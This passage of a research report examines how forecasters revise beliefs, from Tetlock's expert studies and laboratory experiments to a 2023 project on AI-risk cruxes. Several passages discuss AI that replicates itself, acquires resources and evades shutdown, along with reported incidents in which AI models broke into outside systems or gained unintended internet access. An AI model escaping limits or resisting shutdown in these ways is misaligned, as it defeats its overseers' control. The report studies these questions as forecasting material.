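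A near miss is different because it changes the evidence. Anna has learned that the Party fell after a coup that might have saved it, which is more specific than learning only that it fell. Suppose she thinks such a fall had a 5% chance if her view is right and a 15% chance if her rivals' view is right. (The rest of her original 10% and 50% covers falls that were never in doubt.) Her odds now drop by a factor of three instead of five, and her confidence should be 57%. The typical fox ended up almost exactly there, so a good near-miss argument could excuse the foxes' entire shortfall. To justify the hedgehog's 73%, Anna would have to say that events were about two-thirds as likely if her view is right as if the rival one is, when she had said one-fifth beforehand.

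The experts used this argument almost only to excuse their own mistakes. They often said that a wrong prediction had been almost right, but very rarely that a correct one had been almost wrong. If close calls were as common as the experts who had been wrong claimed, many of the correct predictions must have nearly failed too. Collins notes that hardly anybody proposed excusing a rival because the rival's prediction had nearly come true.

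Tetlock found the same double standard in an experiment. He asked experts how they would react if researchers announced new historical evidence, and randomly varied which side it favoured. The experts looked hard for flaws only when they disliked the result. Some hedgehogs defended this openly, saying that challenges to established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny. That is reasonable, since by Bayes's rule a surprising report is more likely to be mistaken than an expected one. But people who hold this view should care a great deal about the quality of contrary evidence, and LeCompte reports that hedgehogs responded to it less than foxes did.

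In chapter 6 of the book, Tetlock tests whether the hedgehogs' excuses explain their lower accuracy scores. Giving partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses, but he had to make the credit implausibly large to close the gap. Adjusting for question difficulty or for "right mistakes" did not close it. Correcting for disputes over whether an event had confirmed a forecast made little difference, because hedgehogs and foxes raised such disputes about equally often. Some hedgehogs replied that the questions were too short-term to show the deep trends they understood. Collins, following Tetlock, answers that the hedgehogs' ideologies varied so much that only a few of them could be right about any such trend.

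These tests measure how accurate the experts were and do not directly show that any one expert was wrong not to change their mind. An expert who says "the conditions were not met" may be correct. The most a researcher can do is write the conditions down beforehand and have somebody else judge whether they were met.

The economist John Cochrane raised a different kind of objection, and Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied to it in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). Cochrane proposed that hedgehogs' strength is understanding causes, so they should be good at conditional forecasts, which the exercises in the book had not captured. Gardner and Tetlock treated this as a hypothesis to test. Even if it is true, it does not excuse hedgehogs' results on belief change, because the prescribed change comes from each expert's own conditional probabilities. The more an expert trusts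 those probabilities, the more a surprising outcome should count against the view behind them.

### Moving too easily

Foxes were more easily misled than hedgehogs by detailed scenarios. In another exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1. When he divided the question into combinations of election results, referendums and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Imagining how something might happen made it seem more likely. The experts then had to bring their totals back to 1. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, but many foxes settled on numbers influenced by the scenarios, which lowered their accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

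The foxes in this exercise changed their minds even though nothing had happened in Canada. Asking a forecaster for a long list of cruxes in an interview might have a similar effect, by making them imagine many routes to the outcome. Recording the long-run forecast before and after the interview would show whether it did.

### Small changes in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock's later work found that the best forecasters change their numbers by small amounts, which might seem to point the other way. *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues including Tetlock, analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. In the part of the tournament the paper covers, participants worked alone and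 could revise a forecast whenever they liked until the question resolved.

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people revised their forecasts, how large their average revision was, and how often they re-entered the same number. For example, someone who gives a president a 25% chance of losing power, re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and later to 9% has made revisions of 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. The least skilled tended to re-enter their first judgment or make infrequent, large revisions.

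The tournament's scoring penalized forecasters for updating late. It used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Each forecast counted every day until the forecaster replaced it. On a question that is open for 100 days and resolves yes, a forecaster who stays at 30% for 90 days and then jumps to 90% scores 0.88. One who starts at 30% and adds six points every ten days, as news comes in, scores 0.43, despite ending at only 84%.

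Frequent revisers looked up more information, scored higher on open-mindedness and improved as a question went on. People who revised in small steps owed their advantage to better first forecasts. They had less to correct, so a poor forecaster would not necessarily improve by making smaller corrections. However, training in probability made forecasters more accurate partly by changing the size of their revisions, which is some evidence that making small revisions itself matters.

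So small changes by hedgehogs and by good tournament forecasters have little in common. The forecaster revises many times while the question is open, and the revisions may be large in total. A hedgehog is asked once, after the outcome is known, when all the evidence should already have had its effect. The tournament data also give no prescribed change to compare a revision with, because participants never said in advance how much a particular event would change their forecasts. A three-point revision might be exactly right, or a tenth of what the forecaster would have promised.

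The two groups also differed in how much they had at stake. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that ideology probably had limited influence in the tournament, since the questions covered many topics and concerned politics outside the United States. Participants had no theory to protect and received regular scores on their performance. Tetlock's earlier experts were judging their own understanding of the subject they had built careers on. In that respect, people who have spent years arguing in public about AI risk are more like those experts than like the tournament's volunteers.

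## Laboratory tests of supposing a fact and learning it

Tetlock's experts changed their beliefs less than their own estimates implied. In related tests by psychologists and economists, students and paid volunteers who had no theories to defend mostly erred the other way. People who only suppose a fact usually respond to it less than people who learn it. If AI forecasters are like these volunteers, Ruth will change her forecast more than she said she would.

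### Cards and an old election

In three experiments with Princeton undergraduates, Zhao and colleagues tested whether people obey the rule of conditioning. The first used decks of 20 cards, each with a green or yellow square on its upper half and a dog or a duck on its lower half. A student watched the whole deck go by, too fast to count, then shuffled it and drew one card face down.

The experimenter uncovered half of the card for 20 students, the learners. If that half showed a green square, for example, the experimenter asked how probable it was that the other half showed a dog. The experimenter showed another 20 students, the supposers, none of the card and asked them how probable a dog was, supposing that the square was green. Each supposer got the same questions as the learner who came just before.

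The learners' answers were on average 9 percentage points from the true proportions and the supposers' were 16 points away, though the two groups should do equally well if people obey the rule. In a second experiment, with new students and decks in which colour and animal were more closely linked, the errors were 13 points for learners and 21 for supposers.

Supposing made people less sensitive to the evidence, so the supposers looked more cautious than the learners only when the evidence was strong. In the first experiment, perfect answers would have been about 13 points from 50%, given what was in the decks. The supposers' answers were 19 points from 50% and the learners' were 14. In the second experiment, perfect answers would have been about 30 points from 50%, and the supposers' were 18 and the learners' 23. The learners' answers became bolder when the evidence became stronger, while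 the supposers' were about equally bold in both experiments.

The third experiment is closer to forecasting. Sixty new students estimated the chances that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election, which they were too young to remember. For the 20 learners, the experimenter looked up one state's result on a website as they watched. If Clinton had won that state, the experimenter asked how likely he was to have won a second state. If he had lost it, the experimenter asked how likely he was to have lost the second. Twenty supposers answered the same questions without seeing any result, and a control group of 20 estimated the chances for the second state alone.

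The control group's average answer was 51%, the supposers' was 53% and the learners' was 64%. The gap between the first two is small enough to be chance, so supposing a result had no detectable effect. Learning a result did have an effect, and it made the answers more accurate. Clinton won both states or lost both in 60% of the pairs, close to the learners' average. The learners' average squared error was 0.18, while the supposers did no better than the 0.25 that anybody can get by always answering 50%.

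If the supposers' answers are treated as conditional forecasts, the implied change is 0.08 in log-odds and the actual change is 0.54, an update ratio of nearly 7. This ratio is unreliable because the implied change is so small and each group had only 20 people. One group supposed the fact and another learned it, so nobody's new belief was compared with their own earlier statement. The learners also watched somebody look up a real result, which may have held their attention better.

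Zhao and colleagues suggest that people asked to suppose the fact could not imagine what it would be like to believe it. The researchers ask readers to picture lions roaming the neighbourhood and say how likely other events would then seem. A forecaster who names a dramatic AI crux has much the same task.

### Balls drawn from bags

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger test with 450 people online. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and estimated how likely the ball was to have come from bag A. More accurate answers raised their chance of a £2 bonus.

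One group of 150 saw the ball's colour before answering. Another group of 150 answered for a single hypothetical colour, for example "suppose the ball is blue". The remaining 150 answered for both possible colours on the same screen. Everyone did this for ten pairs of bags.

People who saw the ball were 7.2 points away from the answer that Bayes's rule gives. Supposing one colour added 4 points to this error, an increase of more than half, and supposing both colours added 2.4. All three groups erred mostly by moving too little from their starting point of 50%, and people who supposed a single colour moved least.

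The size of the effect depended on whether the bags were symmetric. If bag A is 85% blue and bag B is 85% orange, a blue ball favours A as strongly as an orange ball favours B. If A is 30% blue and B is 95% blue, an orange ball is strong evidence for A, but a blue ball is weaker evidence for B. The table gives the share of the prescribed log-odds change that each group made, based on lines Aina and colleagues fitted to the answers.

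| | Symmetric bags | Asymmetric bags |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the colour | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Supposed one colour | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Supposed both colours | 0.83 | 0.63 |

For the symmetric bags in the example, a blue ball should move people's estimates to 85%. These shares correspond to estimates of about 82% for people who saw a blue ball, 76% for people who supposed only that the ball was blue, and 81% for people who supposed each colour in turn.

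Dividing the top row by one of the others gives a rough update ratio for someone who states a conditional forecast like a supposer and later updates like a learner. If they considered a single colour, the ratio is about 1.3 for symmetric bags and 1.2 for asymmetric ones. If they considered both colours, it is 1.04 for symmetric bags and still about 1.2 for asymmetric ones, although the difference behind that last figure is only marginally significant.

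Comparing both outcomes probably helps with symmetric bags because the two answers are mirror images, so participants can check one against the other. Some participants also gave mirror-image answers for asymmetric bags, where they are wrong. These made up 14% of the paired answers for asymmetric bags and explain why errors grew as the bags became more lopsided.

AI cruxes are usually lopsided. For example, a yes would multiply Ruth's odds of AGI by 2.7, while a no would divide them by only 1.4. Researchers should still ask for both conditional forecasts so they can check one against the other, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that asking for both will make forecasters less timid.

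Supposing also made the answers less consistent. When the same problem came up again with the bags swapped, the two answers differed more for people who considered one hypothetical colour than for people who saw the ball. People who considered one hypothetical colour also more often changed their estimates in the same direction for both colours, which violates the law of total probability (14% of cases, against 6%).

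The results were not what economists expected. Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 economists to predict whether people who suppose both colours would be more or less accurate than people who see the colour. Of the 38, 61% expected no significant difference, 37% expected the supposers to be more accurate, and only one expected them to be less accurate.

Aina and colleagues gave the two tasks to different people, because participants who did both might carry over what they learned from one to the other, or repeat an earlier answer to be consistent. This was sensible, but it means that their experiment, like Zhao and colleagues', doesn't test what matters most for cruxes, which is whether a person who states a conditional forecast later updates to match it.

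### What this would mean for Ruth

Ruth says 40% when she supposes that METR will publish a one-month time horizon. If people respond about 1.2 times as strongly to learning a fact as to supposing it, her log-odds would rise by 1.18 instead of 0.98 when METR publishes that result, taking her from 20% to 45%. If the deadline passes without it, she would fall to about 14% instead of 15%. With these larger shifts, her crux would be worth about 40% more than her stated numbers suggest.

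This effect is small enough that, with the noise assumed earlier, a study would need about 100 people whose implied change matched Ruth's to distinguish a ratio of 1.2 from a ratio of 1. That is several times as many as took part in the 2023 project. The effect would be easier to see if people understate dramatic cruxes more than dull ones. The experiment gives some reason to expect this, because supposing reduced accuracy more when the ball was stronger evidence.

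Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, model a person who reasons along a chain of causes and effects, and who can take fewer steps from a hypothetical fact than from an observed one. In one of their examples, two bidders in an auction each know part of what an object is worth. If your low bid wins, the other bidder probably had bad news about the object, so you should value it less. Bidders often miss this with sealed bids, where they have to suppose that they have won, but they do better in an open auction, where they can watch the other person's bids.

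Ruth's chain might run from a long time horizon, to companies handing research over to AI, to faster progress, to AGI. On this theory, she may follow only the first link or two when she names her crux, and go further once she learns the result. If so, stated changes should fall furthest short of actual changes for cruxes that are many steps from the long-run question. Ellis and Spiegler use the theory to organise existing experiments, and nobody has tested it on forecasts.

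Practice may not solve the problem. In Aina and colleagues' experiment, people who supposed both colours became slightly more accurate over the ten rounds, but those who supposed one became less accurate. *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (University of Miami, 2026) summarises research in which people failed to allow for their own later choices even after repeated experience.

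### Facts that people would rather not hear

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions*, got the opposite result when they tested beliefs that people already held, on subjects people care about more than the color of a ball. They surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine subjects, including climate change, gun control and police racism. For each subject, some respondents learned a relevant fact and then gave their opinion. Others said what their opinion would be if the fact were true, and a control group just gave an opinion.

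UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes one of the questions. The FBI reported 6.7 murders per 100,000 people in New York and Los Angeles, the two largest cities with Democratic mayors, and 13.5 in the two largest cities with Republican mayors. People who considered the second figure as a hypothetical said they would be much less inclined to think that Democratic mayors' policies lead to crime. People who learned that it was true gave the same answers as the control group.

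The pattern held on average across the nine subjects, so in this report's terms the update ratio was close to 0. The gap was widest for facts unwelcome to the respondent's political side. The hypothetical answers are probably not a fair baseline, because respondents considered three possible values of each fact on successive pages and may have varied their answers to seem open-minded. But the bias in the bag experiment would make hypothetical answers too small, which works against Lilley and Wheaton's finding.

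They also came closer than the other experimenters to checking a crux. At the end of the survey, people who had answered hypothetically learned the true fact and gave their actual opinions, which mostly matched their hypothetical answers to the same question. On a closely related question, they moved almost as little as people who had never answered hypothetically. A week later, those who had answered hypothetically had also partly moved back.

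Lilley and Wheaton describe this as tying people's hands. The same could happen when researchers re-ask AI forecasters a question in its original wording, since the forecasters may repeat their old number from memory even if nobody shows it to them. A researcher could guard against this by also asking a related question on which the forecaster made no promise. If Ruth goes to 40% on AGI by 2035 but hardly changes her forecast of whether AI will be able to do most office jobs by then, she has probably kept her word without changing her view.

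Welcome facts can have the opposite effect. In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024), people took an IQ test and then saw a number that was either their true rank from 1 to 10 or a random one. They estimated the chance that it was their true rank. People who saw one of the three best numbers gave estimates about 10 points higher than people who saw a worse one. A control group considered every number hypothetically and showed no such difference. Kozakiewicz concludes that real good news is pleasant in a way that hypothetical good news is not, and that people distort their beliefs to enjoy it.

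Forecasters may welcome whatever news proves them right. Someone who has argued for years that AGI is close might change their mind more than they said they would after a sign that it is close, even if the prospect frightens them. Tetlock's hedgehogs behaved this way, making most of the prescribed change in belief when their forecasts came true and little of it when their forecasts failed.

Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, also studied beliefs that participants already held. Participants responded too little to evidence, especially on politically charged statements, but predicted fairly well how far the same evidence would move somebody else. Their largest errors came when the two people held extreme and opposite views, in which case they overestimated how far the other person would move. Worried forecasters and sceptics are in that position, so each side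 may overestimate how much the other will change its mind when its cruxes resolve.

### Why the laboratory and the experts disagree

The results disagree partly because Tetlock compared his experts with Bayes's rule instead of with their own predictions of how far they would update. People in the bag experiment also update less than Bayes's rule requires, even when they can see the ball. The rule would have taken Anna, the invented Soviet specialist, from 80% confidence to 44%. If she discounted the evidence as participants did with asymmetric bags, she would have predicted a drop to about 60% and then dropped to 55%. The typical fox ended up at 59%, so a fox might have matched such a prediction almost exactly, but the typical hedgehog, at 73%, would still have updated too little.

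How far people change their beliefs also depends on the type of question. Tetlock asked how likely it was that an expert's view of the world was right, while AI forecasters usually say how likely a future event is. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, showed people one month's growth in an imaginary firm's share price, then asked them both kinds of question. The correct answer to both was the same number. When asked whether the firm was good or bad, people responded too little in 61% of answers and too much in 24%. When asked to forecast the next month's growth, they responded too little in 40% and too much in 54%. AI forecasters may therefore move further than Tetlock's experts did, even if they are just as attached to their views.

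Payment probably explains little of these results. The students in the card and election experiments received only course credit, while Lilley and Wheaton paid their respondents, whose beliefs still did not change. Aina and colleagues also cite evidence from similar tasks that larger payments do not make people's beliefs more accurate. If so, paying AI forecasters more would not change their update ratios much.

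Reputation is harder to rule out as a cause, because Tetlock's experts had careers at stake. But Lilley and Wheaton's respondents, members of an online survey panel with no professional standing to lose, also resisted unwelcome facts, so attachment to a side seems to be enough to cause resistance. If concern for reputation adds to that resistance, forecasters should update more when they answer anonymously than under their own names.

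The neutral material is probably the most important difference, and it suggests a prediction that a study could test with a single crux. Panel members who have no stake in the argument about AI should move about as far as they said they would, or a little further. Members who have publicly taken a side should move less than they said if the crux resolves against them. The average ratio of actual to stated movement across the whole panel could be near 1 and hide both patterns.

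The experiments were also much shorter: the students and the bag participants answered within seconds or minutes, while Tetlock's experts often waited years. Over that time people forget what they said, so they no longer feel bound by it. The slippage that Lilley and Wheaton saw after one week suggests that update ratios will fall as the wait gets longer, at least for people who dislike the result. Re-asking part of a panel straight after resolution and the rest several months later would test this.

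## The 2023 search for cruxes on AI risk

Few of the volunteers in the laboratory studies had publicly argued for a view on the subject. In spring 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who had long-run forecasts about AI and reasons for them, and who put numbers on their cruxes. No other published project offers such a full set of checkable predictions about how people's views on AI risk would change.

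The project followed a 2022 FRI tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics said the participants had not engaged with each other enough, and others said few of the experts knew machine learning well.

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the follow-up partly to test these complaints. They recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Most came through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community. The long-run question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe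 by 2100. That meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

The project took eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and three question sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments roughly as that side would have put them, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they still disagreed so much. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) later covered the subject in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

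### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks FRI turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. This produced 33 questions. Participants spent about an hour on each of four more and gave written reasons for their forecasts. All but one of the 37 questions were due to resolve by about 2030. The exception was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

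For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their forecast of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers did not ask for the forecast if the answer was no, but calculated it from the other numbers using the law of total probability. Most of the questions were more likely to resolve no, so later checks will most often test this calculated forecast, which the participants may never have seen.

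The researchers scored each question by how much its answer should, on average, reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about catastrophe. They also calculated how much the answer should narrow the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

### The strongest cruxes on each side

The table gives each group's highest-scoring cruxes that resolve by 2030, with median answers. Before considering any crux, the median worried participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

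| Group | Crux | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Worried | Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Worried | An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% |
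| Worried | Most people who have studied alignment closely accept a solution in principle | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Sceptics | Superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Sceptics | An AI is found to have swung a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
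| Sceptics | Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

(Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.)

Each group's top crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably saw a change of view among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign that something had happened to cause it, rather than as a view to copy. But the sceptics' version is partly circular, because it concerns the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, who included nine of the eleven sceptics. The sceptics also held their view firmly. Even if half of those superforecasters came to think the risk was at least 5%, the median sceptic would still say only 1%.

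Participants gave much less weight to the other side's peers. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic's forecast would not change. One sceptic explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". Resolving the question about the researchers should therefore widen the gap between the two sides on average. Riley, a worried participant (the project's report uses aliases), would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, and to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way.

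Some popular topics scored zero with the median person in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before release. Progress in many AI abilities also scored poorly, probably because both groups already expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about whether such a system would want to kill everybody, whether it could, and how soon. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years and the worried group gave 40%, but the sceptics expected most of that risk to come after 2100.

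### The best crux for closing the gap

The crux that both sides could use is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a project with similar aims, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". This was the best question for narrowing the gap for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting a quick version and an hour-long version together. The next best question was best for seven pairs.

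The researchers illustrated its value with the middle pair, Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was worried:

| | Now | Chance of yes | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake are 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would move much more than Blake, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's estimates into a 22% chance of a yes, which gives an average gap of 21.7 points after resolution. The best crux in the study should therefore narrow the gap by about one point. The published figure of 5.35% is slightly higher than this average implies because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. The same question should reduce disagreement more for other pairs, including by 23% for Riley and a sceptic called Flint.

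So this crux narrows the gap mostly if the finding does not occur. Yael has in effect committed to falling from 22.9% to 19.4% if 2030 ends without it, a change of −0.21 in log-odds. Some sceptics' forecasts imply larger falls in log-odds, though they did not state them. Gus was at 0.5%, gave the finding a 3.5% chance and would go to 5% if it occurred, which implies 0.34% if it did not. Kim was at 0.02%, gave it a 0.1% chance and would also go to 5%, which implies 0.015% if it did not occur.

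A group's median hides differences like these and can mislead anyone computing an update ratio, so a check has to use each person's own numbers. In the published table of medians, the worried group is at 25% before the crux resolves, 25% after a yes and 22.78% after a no. No single person could hold those numbers consistently, because with a 25% chance of a yes the last two average 23.3% rather than 25%. An appendix to the same report gives the median update on a yes as 22.9% to 30.5%. The implied change for the worried group is therefore either 0 or 0.39 in log-odds. For the sceptics it is 2.31 according to the table (0.1% to 1%) and 0.92 according to the appendix (0.1% to 0.25%).

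Participants disagreed about whether the same answer should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Eight of the eleven worried participants would become more worried after a yes, and three less worried. Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would be unlikely to reveal these abilities in a test, so a model that did so would probably be on our side. On the question about 15% economic growth, ten participants expected more risk if it happened, eight expected less and four expected no difference. Vincent would go to 60%, because AI that useful would also be powerful enough to do great harm. Stella would go to 1%, because such growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI.

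### Disagreements over the wording

Several participants doubted that a yes on the evaluator question would mean much. James, a sceptic, thought the abilities might exist only in a very weak form ("Yes, but only barely") and pointed out that the question could resolve yes without anyone having been harmed. Blake thought the question was more about whether an evaluator could push a model into the behaviour under test conditions than about what models do unprompted. Eve, another sceptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that the criteria had technically been met.

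Worried participants gave reasons to expect the question to resolve no even if AI became dangerous. Ume doubted that evaluators would think it wise to run such a test on a powerful model in an open enough environment. Zoe thought evading shutdown was much harder than it looked, because copies of a model on rented cloud computers leave logs that people can trace.

When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the project on the LessWrong forum, a reader found several of the question's definitions confusing and raised a similar difficulty. The reader thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for leading models, which are designed for specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of engineers if people had to do it.

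The written criteria leave much of this to judgment. The evaluator decides what counts as "effective". A panel of researchers decides whether an evaluator's aims are similar enough to METR's, and another panel settles the matter if evaluators disagree.

The researchers acknowledged that better wording would reduce such problems but not remove them. They gave the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Somebody who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine an incident that only technically meets the criteria. The two then give different forecasts conditional on a yes, though they might agree about any particular event. This affects the update ratio, because a sceptic could reasonably change their forecast far more than they said they would if the event turns out to be alarming.

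Thinking for longer also changed how people interpreted a question. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant would have raised their estimate of AI risk to 37% if this happened. When the question was asked again and people spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, which means they now saw the disasters as a sign of safety rather than danger. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

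### The cruxes in December 2026

FRI does not appear to have announced a resolution for any of the 37 questions, and most of the leading ones cannot have resolved. The two about superforecasters' opinions depend on surveys in 2030. No two of the four powers have declared war on each other, and a war would have to begin by the start of 2029 to last a year before the deadline. There is no generally accepted solution to alignment. The question about the five alignment researchers requires at least three of them to say their estimate has halved, which is hard to check for any who never published a starting number.

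The evaluator question also remains open, though events have come closer to resolving it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. This is some evidence about acquiring resources, but it does not show that a model could copy itself onto those systems and survive attempts to remove it. The finding also comes from a developer, not an evaluator like METR. No evaluator appears to have reported all three abilities together.

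People could already dispute the answer to the question about disabling an AI system. The qualifying behaviour includes hacking on the system's own initiative and getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it. Anthropic's models hacked real systems, but in tests that set them hacking tasks. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Somebody could argue that this was an attempt to disable a system that had escaped its limits, and somebody else could answer that an eleven-day pause does not count as disabling a system, or that the model had not sought power. The answer matters for a check on the sceptics because their median forecast was 0.2% after a yes and 0.12% after a no, and nine of the eleven said that a yes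 would make them more worried.

One crux has resolved in substance. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023 the median worried participant put the chance at 10% and the median sceptic at 20%. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and its proof in November 2026 used AI. For the question to resolve formally, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to agree that the key pieces came from prompting an AI system.

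Six of the nine sceptics who answered said that a yes would not affect their forecast of catastrophe, and three said that it would make them more worried. The median implied change is therefore zero, so an update ratio cannot be calculated, but the sceptics' answers can still be tested. If those six have raised their forecasts because of the proof, they understated the crux's effect, as did the students in the card experiments who only supposed a fact.

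The worried group's published medians are 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, which suggests that the proof would reassure them. But in the appendix that counts how many people would move in each direction, seven of the eight who answered would become more worried. (Some rows in that appendix seem to be mislabeled, but this one appears to be right.) Both results can be true if one very worried person would lower their estimate a lot, since that would pull the median down while everyone else's estimates rose a little.

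We have to infer the size of a typical move from the information score. Someone whose forecast was 25%, and who thought the event 10% likely, would match the median worried participant's score by saying they would rise to about 32.5% if it happened, a change of 0.37 in log-odds. This is a rough estimate, which the individual answers would replace.

Another crux is whether an AI system will, in 2030, forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. That crux is nearly met. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. The worried forecasters' median would be 26% after a yes and 21% after a no. The sceptics' median would be 0.2% after a yes and 0.1% after a no, but most sceptics again said that the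 answer would make no difference to them.

The first cruxes to come close to resolving are therefore ones that most sceptics had already dismissed. Sceptics could respond to advances in AI's abilities exactly as they said they would and still barely change their forecasts. The researchers also did not ask how people's views would change if several surprising events happened together, so nobody has stated a forecast for a world in which AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, matched professional forecasters and broken into real computer systems.

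### How the forecasts moved during the project

No crux resolved in April or May 2023, yet 15 of the 22 forecasts changed, not counting one sceptic's correction of a typing error. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of that group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public. One had decided that AI might take over without killing everyone, and another had found the record of early humans driving related species extinct less bleak than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

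The sceptics' median forecast barely changed, from 0.10% to 0.12%, but individual sceptics made large changes relative to their low forecasts. Five went up, four went down and one stayed the same, with a typical change of 0.55 in log-odds across all ten. That is more than half the sceptics' median implied change on the evaluator question, which the appendix gives as 0.92, and it is close to the noise assumed earlier in the sample-size calculation. Not all of this movement was noise, since one sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a dangerous period in which AI systems are gaining control but are not yet clearly superior. But another doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher.

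One sceptic, whose forecast was one in a hundred million, guessed on a call that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. The sceptic then reasoned, "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," and raised it tenfold, as the averaging rule requires. The same person later raised it tenfold again, to one in a million, admitting that there was very little logic behind the second increase.

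These shifts complicate any later check. Yael started from 22.9% on the evaluator question and in effect promised to move to 19.4% if the answer was no. On a question about robots, Yael started from 17.5%, already below the promised number with four years left before the deadline. If the evaluator question resolves no and Yael is at 17.5% at the end of 2030, a researcher who starts from 22.9% will find an update ratio of about 1.6, while one who starts from 17.5% will find that Yael did not move.

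### Asking the participants again

No published work appears to have followed up with the 22 participants. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that when most of the questions resolve in 2030, they will know which side's short-run forecasts were more accurate. They left open how much that should increase trust in the same side's forecasts about 2100. They also warned that people may not update as they say they will, but their suggestions for further research did not include surveying the same people again.

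The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has released the anonymised individual answers and its analysis code, so anyone can calculate each participant's implied change in belief for every question that resolves. Only FRI can match the aliases to people and ask them what they think now.

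## Surveys that asked about AI abilities before they arrived

Most of the 2023 project's cruxes will not resolve until 2030. FRI has since helped run two surveys in which people imagined that AI had reached some measurable ability, such as a given score on a test. Testers can check conditions like these much sooner, and an AI model met one about two months after the forecasters finished answering.

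### Would AI speed up its own development?

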